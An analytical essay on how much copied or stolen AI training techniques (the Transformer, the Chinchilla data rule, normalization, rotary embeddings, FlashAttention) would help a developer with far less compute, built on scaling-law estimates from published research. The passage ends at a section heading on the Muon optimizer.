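# What stolen AI techniques are worth to a rival with less compute

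## How much a technique is worth at different amounts of compute

AI developers improve their models by using more compute and by finding better techniques. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into developing, training and running a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Better techniques, such as better architectures, optimizers or mixtures of training data, produce a better model from the same compute.

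Governments can stop chips at a border, but techniques can spread through researchers who change jobs, papers that describe methods, and intruders who copy a developer's whole recipe, meaning the full set of techniques and settings behind a model. The value of a copied recipe to a developer with few chips depends on whether techniques that work in a very large training run help a smaller one as much.

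### What the compute goes on

A developer needs compute for experiments, the final training run, and serving. Experiments are trial runs that test whether an idea works. The final training run produces the model that the developer releases. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually continues with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Serving means answering users after the model is released. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by the research institute Epoch AI, divides the largest developers' chips into the same three categories.

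Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on compute for serving users. Epoch AI also compared OpenAI with the much smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), and found that the final training run was the smaller part of research and training spending at all three. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Here, "compute-rich" describes developers near the top in compute spending, and "compute-poor" describes those with about a tenth as much or less.

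A stolen technique may not help with all three. Multi-query attention, for example, changes how a model uses earlier text. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) finds, from the original results, that it saved roughly no training compute but made the model about twelve times faster at generating text. A rival that stole it would need less compute to serve its model but would not get a better one. The measures below count only training compute, so they miss this kind of benefit.

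### Scaling laws and the compute-equivalent gain

More compute lowers a model's error at a fairly regular rate, and a scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that captures the rate. A simple version is

L − E = A × C^(−a)

where L is the model's error in predicting text, E is a floor that no model gets under because text is partly unpredictable, C is training compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to the data. (Fuller versions also include the model's size and the amount of training data.) The exponent a sets how fast compute pays off. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted a value of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. At that value, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times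 the compute.

Because returns to compute are this regular, other improvements can be measured in compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Sanderson and colleagues measured it directly on small language models. They trained a baseline model for 50,000 steps and noted its error, then added a technique, trained again, and counted the steps until the new model reached the same error. A model that reached that error in 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2. A developer's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by the gain of its techniques. Epoch AI, in an essay on software progress, describes the same quantity as the larger compute budget a developer in effect has once its methods improve.

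For a long time researchers quoted the gain from better algorithms as one number. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or roughly a threefold gain each year. The estimate assumes that software quality depends only on the date. Epoch AI's essay, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, calls this "clearly false", since some labs have better algorithms and data than others. The estimate is therefore poorly suited to comparing a leader with a poorer rival.

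Expressing a technique's gain as a single number also assumes that the gain is the same at every size of run. Gundlach and colleagues instead express it as a function, f(C), which can vary with compute. If the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. On a graph of capability against compute (with compute on a logarithmic scale), a constant gain shifts the line to the left without changing its slope, while a varying gain changes the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same distinction, calling the first kind of progress scale-invariant and the second scale-dependent.

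The scaling law gives the size of the tilt. Suppose the old method has exponent a and the new one has exponent a′, with the same floor E. Setting the two errors equal, a developer that spends B on the new method has an effective compute of

k × B^(a′/a)

where k is a constant that absorbs the two values of A. Divide by B and the gain is k × B^(a′/a − 1). With equal exponents the power is zero and the gain is k at every budget. With a′ 30 percent larger than a, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. With a′ smaller than a, it shrinks as compute grows.

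The size of a technique's gain depends on the method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of Transformers that use mixture of experts, an architecture that activates only a small part of the model for each piece of text, and suppose that each is trained with more compute than the last. The models' gain over the LSTM, the older type of network that the Transformer displaced, grows about 63 percent a year, but their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2. A thief should therefore care about the gain over its own current recipe, which may already contain most of what it steals.

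Combining the separate gains of stolen techniques will also overstate what they are worth together. When the same researchers multiplied the individually measured gains of all the changes between their LSTM and their modern Transformer, they got 21.7, but the changes made together gave a gain of 7.9.

### Cheaper for everyone at once

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names two effects of an efficiency gain on a field of competitors. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that every actor gets a better model for the same budget. On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect shifts the curve left and the performance effect shifts it up. These are two descriptions of the same shift, so in the simple case the effects occur together.

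An AI capability can quickly become affordable to more developers. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of that fall and better algorithms for the rest.

To show what happens to the ranking, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor that pushes the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. They also imagine a "Capability X" that appears once a model passes some level of performance. At the start, none of the three can reach X. An efficiency improvement gives all of them better models, but only the large investor reaches X. The company reaches it after a second improvement and the individual after a third. By then, the large investor and the company are both well past X. The gap in access to X has closed, but the three still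 rank in the same order by performance.

The example assumes that investment stays constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that nobody uses a model that someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. They also keep their best methods unpublished. OpenAI, for example, described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy limits both effects to the leader. If rivals steal the improvement, the field returns to something like the three-investor example, in which one investor still leads.

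Efficiency gains sometimes help developers with less compute more than they help the leader. Where performance has a ceiling, the leader gains little from further efficiency, while the others can still improve. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, for example, and nobody has gained much by being better at it since. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, also helps the leader less. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, it lowers the compute needed for capabilities that some larger model already has, but doesn't give the leading developer more advanced ones.

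### Ten units against one

The numbers in this example are invented. A leader has 10 units of compute and a rival has 1. Both begin with the same method, so the leader has 10 times as much effective compute. The leader then finds a better technique and keeps it secret, but the rival later steals it.

| How the gain changes with scale | Leader's gain | Rival's gain | Leader's effective compute | Rival's effective compute, before and after theft | Gap before theft | Gap after theft |
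|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 | 6 | 60 | 1, then 6 | 60:1 | 10:1 |
| Grows with the run | 6 | 3 | 60 | 1, then 3 | 60:1 | 20:1 |
| Shrinks with the run | 2 | 6 | 20 | 1, then 6 | 20:1 | 3.3:1 |

Theft narrows the gap in every row, as it does whenever the technique helps the rival at all. The gap after theft is the compute ratio multiplied by the leader's gain and divided by the rival's. If the gain is the same at both scales, it cancels out, leaving the 10:1 gap in chips. If the gain grows with scale, theft cuts the rival's deficit to a third but still leaves it further behind than before anyone found the technique (20:1 compared with 10:1). The rival makes up for some of its missing chips only if the gain shrinks with scale.

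Suppose a capability requires 5 units of effective compute and the rival starts with 1. With the constant or shrinking gain, the stolen technique brings the rival to 6 units, which is enough. With the growing gain, it reaches only 3. If the capability instead requires 10 units, the leader's level before it found any techniques, the rival falls short in all three rows because a sixfold gain does not make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. To reach 10 units, the rival needs several techniques, more chips, or time for its own methods to improve.

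The tilt in the middle row is within the range measured in experiments. A gain that doubles over a tenfold rise in compute corresponds to an exponent 30 percent larger, and the biggest difference in the training experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, between the Transformer and the LSTM, is about 39 percent. In the example, a 39 percent difference would make the leader's gain about 2.4 times the rival's. So a rival with one-tenth of the leader's compute would keep a good part of even a strongly scale-dependent gain, if the fitted slopes hold in runs vastly larger than those experiments. The common intuition that such a technique is useless to a smaller lab comes from comparing runs whose compute differs by a factor of millions.

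If the numbers in the bottom row followed a pair of scaling laws, the new method's exponent would be only about half the old one's, and the old method would be better past roughly 43 units of compute. A leader would abandon the technique by that point. Techniques whose gains shrink with scale are valuable to a lab with little compute, but no single one can be worth more to it than its gain at small scale, which here is a factor of 6.

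The example leaves out the leader's response. Epoch AI notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that a compute-rich lab can also copy a rival's innovations, especially when the rival publishes its models. It adds that even a lab that learned every detail of a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

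### Two views of a stolen recipe

Nobody in this debate doubts that techniques matter. The disagreement is over how the gain changes with scale, and it produces two positions.

One view is that a recipe is worth little without matching compute. The best evidence for it is historical. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains they can account for up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grew with the size of the training run. They conclude that frontier developers improved by a factor of tens of thousands, while small developers' progress was closer to that of hardware.

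Patel and Han, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (September 2026), argue that the main contribution of work on model design was to make larger amounts of compute usable. Long runs on big clusters fail when training signals explode or vanish, memory runs out, or communication between chips becomes too slow. A fix for a failure that only occurs in very large runs is useless to a lab that will never start one. Even after copying the techniques, a lab short of chips must split them between training, experiments and serving users.

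On the other view, efficient techniques help most where compute is scarce, because a poor lab can't make up for waste by buying more compute, as a rich lab can. Patel and Han also conjecture that useless training text displaces something useful in a small model, which has little capacity, while a large model has capacity to spare and may do better with more text of lower average quality. They ran only small experiments.

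Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that a shortage of compute also pushes labs towards risky methods that might save a lot of it, while a leader with runs many times larger tends to stay with what works because it loses many times more when a gamble fails. If that is right, a lab with less compute may make better use of an efficient technique than the lab it came from.

Some of the evidence cited for this second view actually supports a constant gain. Sanderson and colleagues show that certain techniques improve even very small models, and they conclude that limits on hardware cannot stop progress. That is a sound argument against the idea that a lab with few chips must stagnate, but it does not show that the lab narrows the gap. A technique that works equally well at every scale, as in the top row of the table, leaves the gap at 10:1. Their survey also found the largest gains among the techniques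 that depend on compute.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. Someone worried that a hostile government will train a model that can find software flaws wants to know whether the thief reaches that capability, so the speed of the access effect matters most. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates that speed for models released from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to match a capability that some model had already shown fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, though the author's forecast for the following year ranged from 2 to 200. At rates close to those of 2023 to 2025, having a tenth as many chips delays a capability by about a year or less, even without theft.

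A stolen technique may quickly give a rival a capability it lacked (the access effect) without helping it catch up, because the same technique may also move the leader ahead. In trading or cyber conflict, where the better system wins, a small lead can be worth more than the capability itself. The same theft could be alarming because of the capability the rival gains, but do little harm to the leader's position.

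## The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule: gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues calculated that if the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months from 2014 to 2023, the total gain over the methods of 2014 would be 22,000-fold. A lab that could get that gain by copying methods would have little reason to worry about its shortage of chips. How much of it a small lab could get depends on where the gain comes from.

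The 22,000-fold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law, with separate terms for model size and amount of training data, to 231 language models. They assumed that the effective amount of both grew by a constant percentage with each year of publication. Versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted held-out results about as well, so they could not tell from the data whether better methods gave the same proportional gain at every scale or a gain that grew with scale. They call the extrapolation naive, and they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. Their confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, which over nine years gives a total gain of between about three million and about 200.

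### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to trace the 22,000 to individual techniques in a November 2025 paper that they have since revised. They began with ablations, which means swapping out one component of a model and measuring how much worse the model gets. They started from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and trained variants of it on web text, each with one component replaced. Then they counted the compute that each variant needed to get to an error of 5.3, the lowest that all the variants reached.

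Most of the gains were small. SwiGLU, a newer version of the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a gain of 1.17x. A newer way of encoding each word's position gave 1.44x. Moving normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, from after each layer's main computation to before it gave 1.87x. Adam, the standard optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into corrections to the model), gave 1.67x over an older one. Three common schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of those corrections, were within 5 percent of each other.

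The gains also overlap. The researchers built a "Retro Transformer", close to the original 2017 design, by reverting the activation formula, the normalization, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule all at once. The separate gains from these four changes multiply to 3.55, but the modern version beat the retro one by a factor of only 1.33. The same overlap explains why the total gain since the LSTM is 7.9 rather than 21.7. The researchers compare reverting a single part to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Testing changes one at a time therefore exaggerates what each is worth. The 1.33 is not very firm, because it comes from lines fitted through many runs, and individual training curves give 2.7 instead.

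If a small lab still training 2017-style Transformers had stolen all four changes, it would have cut its compute use by a quarter, or by a little under two-thirds on the more generous figure. That is a useful saving, but far short of a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues add published estimates for improvements they could not test well at this size: at most 2 for mixture of experts, 1.68 for better tokenizers (which split text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model reads) and at most 3 for better data. Even if all of these multiply cleanly with the 7.9, the total stays below 100, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

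### Two slopes

They next tested the explanation that small runs can't show the missing part. They trained three families of models: the modern Transformer, the retro one, and an LSTM modelled on good practice from before the Transformer. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. Each family got the same amount of learning-rate tuning. They then subtracted the floor, which they put at 1.9, and fitted a power law through the best results at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

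The lines for the modern and retro Transformers were almost parallel, as were the lines for the two optimizers. The LSTM's line was flatter, with an exponent of about 0.067 against 0.093 for the modern Transformer. That difference looks small, but it is enough to produce very large gains.

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the error down to 3.4 above the floor. Reducing that 3.4 by about a quarter, to 2.5, takes 27 times as much compute for the Transformer, whose exponent is 0.093, and nearly 100 times as much for the LSTM, whose exponent is 0.067. The LSTM's compute therefore grows by a factor 3.6 times as large as the Transformer's, which widens the gap from 7.9 times to about 29 times, the figure Gundlach and colleagues report at the lower target.

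The Transformer's lead grew between the two targets, with no change to the Transformer itself, because the LSTM's compute requirement rises faster as error falls. Halving the error above the floor takes about 31,000 times the compute with the LSTM and 1,700 times with the Transformer. When the researchers extrapolated the trends to the compute that leading developers used in 2017, the Transformer's lead was about 77-fold.

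Other estimates of the same switch are mostly lower. Sanderson and colleagues put it at 20 to 50 for runs of around 10^19 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with a figure of 60 that they credit to Ho and colleagues, who took it (as 61) from an older test on machine translation. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. It barely changes between a run of 10^22 FLOP and one of 10^25, but their formula left almost no room for the gain to grow with scale, because it gives the Transformer a fixed proportional cut in error and the same exponents as every other architecture.

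### Splitting compute between model and text

The other technique whose value grows with scale is a rule for dividing up compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model trains on. For a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can read only half as much text. A fuller scaling law has a term for each:

L = E + P / N^p + Q / D^q

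L and E are again the error and the floor, and P, Q, p and q are fitted constants. The model term shrinks as the model grows and the data term shrinks as the text grows, so a developer wants the split that makes their sum smallest.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake to small test runs, a fixed-length warm-up phase at the start of training, and not counting the parameters that turn each token into numbers, which are a large share of a small model.

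An example with invented numbers shows why so basic a mistake could go unnoticed. Suppose the model term and the data term both start at 1 and both exponents are 0.3. One lab divides its growth evenly between parameters and text. Another puts three-quarters of its growth, counted in powers of ten, into parameters. After a 10,000-fold rise in compute, the even lab has 100 times the parameters and 100 times the text, and each term has fallen to 0.25, for a total of 0.50. The lopsided lab has 1,000 times the parameters but only 10 times the text. Its model term has fallen to 0.13 but its data term only to 0.50, for a total of 0.63, and it would need about 9 times as much compute to match the even lab. After a 100-fold rise it would need only 1.6 times as much, and after a tenfold rise 1.1 times. The better rule therefore saves almost no compute near the size where the two rules agree, and a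 lot far above it.

Gundlach and colleagues ran this comparison with the published formulas, taking the Chinchilla rule as correct. The two rules perform about equally in the range that Kaplan's team tested, and the gap between them grows above it. The gap is 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels and stays below tenfold for most runs at current sizes. Ho and colleagues had found a gap of 2 to 4 times for large models with the same kind of calculation. Both results assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and outsiders can't tell which rule many of them used.

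*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by a self-described non-expert, gives two reasons why the correction took so long. It made little difference until runs became huge, and finding it required many expensive runs of different sizes. Both reasons seem right, and they suggest that a lab short of compute would have been unlikely to discover the rule or to lose much by not having it.

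### How the pieces add up

Gundlach and colleagues combine the gains at the compute that notable models used each year, and account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM by 2023. The switch from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6, most of it from the published estimate for mixture of experts. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains make up the 88 percent share that grows with the size of the run.

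An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, with 725 from the switch to the Transformer. The revision halved the total, but the two large items still dominate, so the conclusion is the same. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is now more than six times the paper's total, up from about three times. The wider gap matters less than it might seem, because the interval around their estimate runs from 200 to three million, which includes both totals and many others.

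This mechanism explains how a fit based only on dates could show steady progress. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so later models were generally larger, and a gain that grows with size will look like one that grows with time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew tenfold in that period, the fit would show about 40 percent progress a year even though methods had not changed after the switch.

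The same mechanism explains the 63 percent yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues measure against the LSTM and the zero growth they measure against an ordinary Transformer. Against a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule, the growth rate varies with the size of the run. Each figure is correct for its baseline. A rival that already trains Transformers by the Chinchilla rule has nearly all of the 3,360 without stealing anything, so rapid progress since 2017 is little evidence of how much the leader's current secrets would add.

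### How far the lines will stretch

The weakest part of this account is how far its conclusions go beyond the experiments. Epoch AI points out in its essay on software progress that, in the first version, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP while the claims extended to 10^23. Over that range, small errors in the exponents lead to large errors in the estimated gain. With the fitted exponents, a developer's gain from the Transformer grows about 90-fold when its own compute grows 100,000-fold. If the LSTM's true exponent were 10 percent higher, the gain would grow about 20-fold.

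The LSTM's exponent is also less certain than the Transformer's. The Transformer's exponent matches independent work, which found values between 0.092 and 0.106 with the same tokenizer and similar data, though Hoffmann's team got 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer. The researchers found very little published work on scaling LSTMs to check their LSTM exponent against, and they acknowledge that a thorough search for good settings at every size might improve it. Poor settings have misled the field before, when many researchers thought plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

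Earlier studies have mixed results on whether architecture changes the slope. One on speech models also found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, while two others, one of them on machine translation, found little difference in exponents between architectures or optimizers. The direction of the effect is plausible and has some independent support, but the estimate of its size at 10^22 FLOP rests on one set of runs, which Epoch AI says were small because the team was short of compute.

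Better data could instead explain at least part of the 22,000. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than a technique that needs bigger runs. It also reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the original estimate may be wrong. Better labs tend to have both more compute and better methods, and correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that its first version came close to matching the 22,000 while leaving out several improvements that surely helped, such as the ones that let models handle long texts. If those improvements contributed, some other number in the total must be too high.

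The account also stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times more pretraining compute, but their experiments give no evidence on whether that gain grows with scale. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suspects in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that it does, though it says there is no conclusive evidence. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successes, so a model too weak to succeed at least occasionally has nothing to learn from.

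### Progress with the compute held still

For a developer short of chips, progress at the size of run its chips allow matters more than progress at the frontier. Forethought calculated both rates from the paper's first version. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency along the frontier rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer that stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, or roughly half as fast. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the single jump to the Transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

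The figure of 155 may be too high. The discussion section of the same early version of the paper gives only about 20-fold progress at 10^18 FLOP over roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would deliver in hardware. The figures of 155 and 20 are hard to reconcile, and a reasonable range for a small developer is between them.

Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, provides a check that doesn't depend on these models. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into guessed factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for engineering suited to particular chips, and 8 for better data. Without the hardware gain, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a doubling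 about every 13 months. The agreement with Forethought is partly luck, because nanochat's largest factor is data, which the 155 leaves out. Still, a small developer's progress looks well above zero, though slower than the well-known figure of a doubling every eight months.

Forethought concludes that if many improvements pay off only in larger training runs, a cap on the size of runs would stay effective for longer than a steady threefold gain each year implies, because fewer improvements would help developers under the cap. The same reasoning applies to a developer that can't buy enough chips, since the shortage also limits the size of its runs.

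### What a thief would have gained

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. Suppose instead that a leader had kept both secret and a rival still using LSTMs had copied them. At 2023 compute, the two together would give a gain of about 1,300 times (352 × 3.7), if the extrapolation is right. With the fitted exponents, that gain shrinks by a factor of about 2.45 for every tenfold drop in compute, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would gain about 530 times.

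The leader starts with 10 times the rival's compute. While only the leader has the techniques, its advantage in effective compute is 13,000:1. The theft cuts that to about 25:1, which is still wider than the 10:1 gap when both were training LSTMs. But the rival now has 53 times the effective compute the leader had then, so it can easily reach any capability the leader could reach before the discovery. If the rival had only a hundredth of the leader's compute, the techniques would multiply its effective compute by a little over 200, just enough to pass the leader's old position.

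Stolen techniques help a much smaller lab less. A lab that trains at 10^18 FLOP when the leader trains at 10^22 would need a 10,000-fold gain to match what the leader could do with LSTMs. By Forethought's figure, everything in the catalogue up to 2025 gives a 155-fold gain at that size. The lab's models would be far better than before, but its effective compute would still be under 2 percent of what the leader had before discovering any of these techniques.

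The Chinchilla rule alone is an even clearer case. Forethought estimates that it performs about as well as the rule it replaced at around 10^20 FLOP. A lab training at that size would have seen no change in its models from stealing the rule in 2022, while a developer at the frontier got almost four times as much out of the same chips.

A small lab that expects to get more chips has another reason to want such a secret. The Transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of only 7.9 in the smallest comparison, a gap that a well-tuned older method might partly hide, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a technique could even do worse at small sizes and win at large ones. With a stolen recipe, the lab would know which method to build on before it had the compute to find out for itself. But the advantage would not last long once its compute grew. Forethought argues that such a technique becomes harder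 to miss as runs get larger, and that even a badly built Transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of a hundred at today's scale.

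## Small-scale techniques: normalization, position encoding, the Muon optimizer and data filtering

A lab limited to small training runs gets nothing from the Chinchilla rule and only part of the benefit of the Transformer. Other techniques work in runs of almost any size, and at least one helps small runs most. These look like the best techniques for a rival with few chips to steal.

In May 2025, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tried to separate techniques of this kind from those that need scale. They compared each new technique with its predecessor at two levels of compute, and called it scale-dependent if most of the gain appeared only at the higher level. They couldn't afford large runs, so they based most of the sorting on results in the original papers. They classed layer normalization, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention as scale-invariant. The scale-dependent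 group included the Transformer, mixture of experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention (in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones).

### Three techniques that work in small models

Batch normalization rescales each number inside a network using its average and spread across a batch of training examples. This works badly for text, where batches vary in size and the averages become unreliable. Layer normalization, which replaced it, uses the average and spread within a single example, so the other examples in the batch have no effect.

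Rotary position embeddings give a Transformer information about word order. Attention, the operation that compares each token with the others, ignores order on its own, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look alike. The original Transformer marked each token's position by adding a fixed pattern of waves to it. The rotary method instead rotates each token's list of numbers by an angle proportional to its position. When attention compares token 10 with token 7, position affects the result only through the difference between their angles, which depends on how far apart the tokens are. The rotation adds almost no compute.

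FlashAttention changes how a chip computes attention without changing the results. Comparing n tokens with each other produces a table of n × n entries, which a modern chip can compute much faster than it can move in and out of its main memory. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks to reduce the amount of data moved.

Sanderson and colleagues tested these on small copies of GPT-2, using nanoGPT, a public training program. The first version of their paper gives these gains in training compute:

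| Technique | Estimated from the original papers | Measured on a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.67 | 2.24–2.35 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.7 | 1.42–1.54 |
| FlashAttention | 2–4 | 0.71–0.81 |
| These three together | not estimated | 3.03–3.14 |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 0.91 |

The rotary result is close to the 1.44 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for a newer position encoding, which is some reassurance about both.

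The FlashAttention figure looks like a loss because the team counted compute by multiplying the number of training steps by the share of the chip's top speed that the run achieved. FlashAttention raised that share from 11.3 to 15.0 percent, so each step seemed to use more compute. It also cut the training time from 330 minutes to 250. Multiplying the share by the time gives about 37 minutes of full-speed work in both cases, so the amount of calculation was the same and the chip wasted less time. The gain is 1x in FLOP, meaning no gain, and about 1.3x in chip time, which is the measure that matters for a lab that can't buy more chips.

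A revised version of the paper covers two model sizes, of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Together the three techniques gave a gain of 3.5 on the smaller model but only about 1.8 on the larger one. The drop more likely comes from the set-up than from model size. Both models trained for the same 50,000 steps, far short of the 600,000 or so that the full-size nanoGPT model needs to finish learning, and a gain measured partway through training can differ a lot from the final one. If the gain did shrink with model size, the techniques would favor rivals with less compute. But if that trend continued, they would be doing harm by about 250 million parameters, and developers use rotary embeddings, FlashAttention and close relatives of layer normalization in models a thousand times that size.

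The three techniques seem to be worth a factor of about 2 to 4 to a small lab whose recipe lacks them. Few labs lack them, since all three are public and widely used.

### What the multi-query test could not measure

There is much less evidence on techniques that need scale. In the first version of the paper, multi-query attention was the only such technique with a usable result. Mixture of experts did not fit in such a small model, and a simple implementation of sparse attention gave a gain of about 0.5, which the team considered unreliable.

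Multi-query attention was a poor choice for the nanoGPT experiment, which counted only training compute, because the method is meant to save memory and generate text faster. Attention compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and takes in the values of the tokens that match. A Transformer does this in many parallel units called heads, and while it generates text it has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set of keys and values, so a model with 32 heads stores a thirty-second as much. A gain of 0.91 is roughly what one would expect from a method that gives up a little quality to save memory. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, later variants won back most of the lost quality and kept the memory savings.

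Sanderson and colleagues defend their classification by arguing that memory was not a major concern for the small models of 2019, so the benefit became apparent only as models grew. Their argument reasonably explains the technique's late adoption, but the twelvefold speed-up in generating text that they cite comes from the original 2019 tests, on translation models that were tiny by current standards. So the speed-up was measurable at small scale, and anyone could have calculated the memory saving at large scale from the number of attention heads.

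The revised paper reports that the scale-dependent techniques hurt the smaller model and neither helped nor hurt the larger one, which had 110 million parameters. This trend fits the theory, but it is weak evidence of a large gain at 100 billion parameters. The experiments confirm that some techniques help small models, but leave open whether the others need large ones.

### Where the 99 percent comes from

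The same team nevertheless thinks that scale-dependent techniques produced nearly all of the cumulative historical gain. Josephson (2025), one of the paper's authors, puts the share at "perhaps ~99%" in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, but does not show the calculation.

The survey estimates gains of 20 to 50 times from the Transformer, 4.8 to 7 times from sparse attention and about 7 times from mixture of experts, which multiply to between 670 and 2,450. The three scale-invariant techniques multiply to between 6 and 11. Compared directly as multipliers, the smaller group is about 1 percent of the total, which matches Josephson's figure. But gains multiply, so it is more natural to divide credit on a logarithmic scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did to get their 88 percent. On that scale, the survey's estimates give the scale-dependent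 group between three-quarters and four-fifths of the credit. The 99 percent therefore comes mostly from comparing the multipliers directly. It also depends on a list of only seven techniques, which leaves out improvements in data.

The sources agree fairly well on the size of the smaller group. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarizes the work of Gundlach and colleagues, puts the combined gain from the scale-invariant techniques they tested at less than tenfold. That is a good estimate of what a developer with few chips could have gained from a decade of such techniques if it had started with none of them.

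The Transformer gave a large benefit even at small scale, so it does not fit well with Josephson's further claim that the big techniques often give little or no benefit there. The survey's estimate of the gain starts from a base Transformer that took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, while the best earlier system on the same translation task took 7.7 × 10^19. The Transformer therefore needed less than a twentieth of the compute, at a scale where almost any lab can now train.

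This matters for theft because a rival could find a technique for itself if the technique proves useful in small tests. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, argues that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress did not slow even though few labs could run tests at full scale. Josephson replies that what leading labs call a small experiment now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than an independent researcher has. Both can be right, since large labs may learn a great deal from tests that are small for them but out of reach for a rival with a hundredth of the budget. Sanderson and colleagues add that the leader may even find more of the scale-invariant techniques, because a lab with more compute can try far more ideas when the tests are small. If so, a rival short of chips has something to gain from stealing small-scale techniques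 too.

Each technique is probably worth only a modest gain. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and once in a while about 10x. Ten secrets worth 1.2x each would give a gain of about 6x if their effects simply multiplied, but tests by Gundlach and colleagues suggest they would not.

### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

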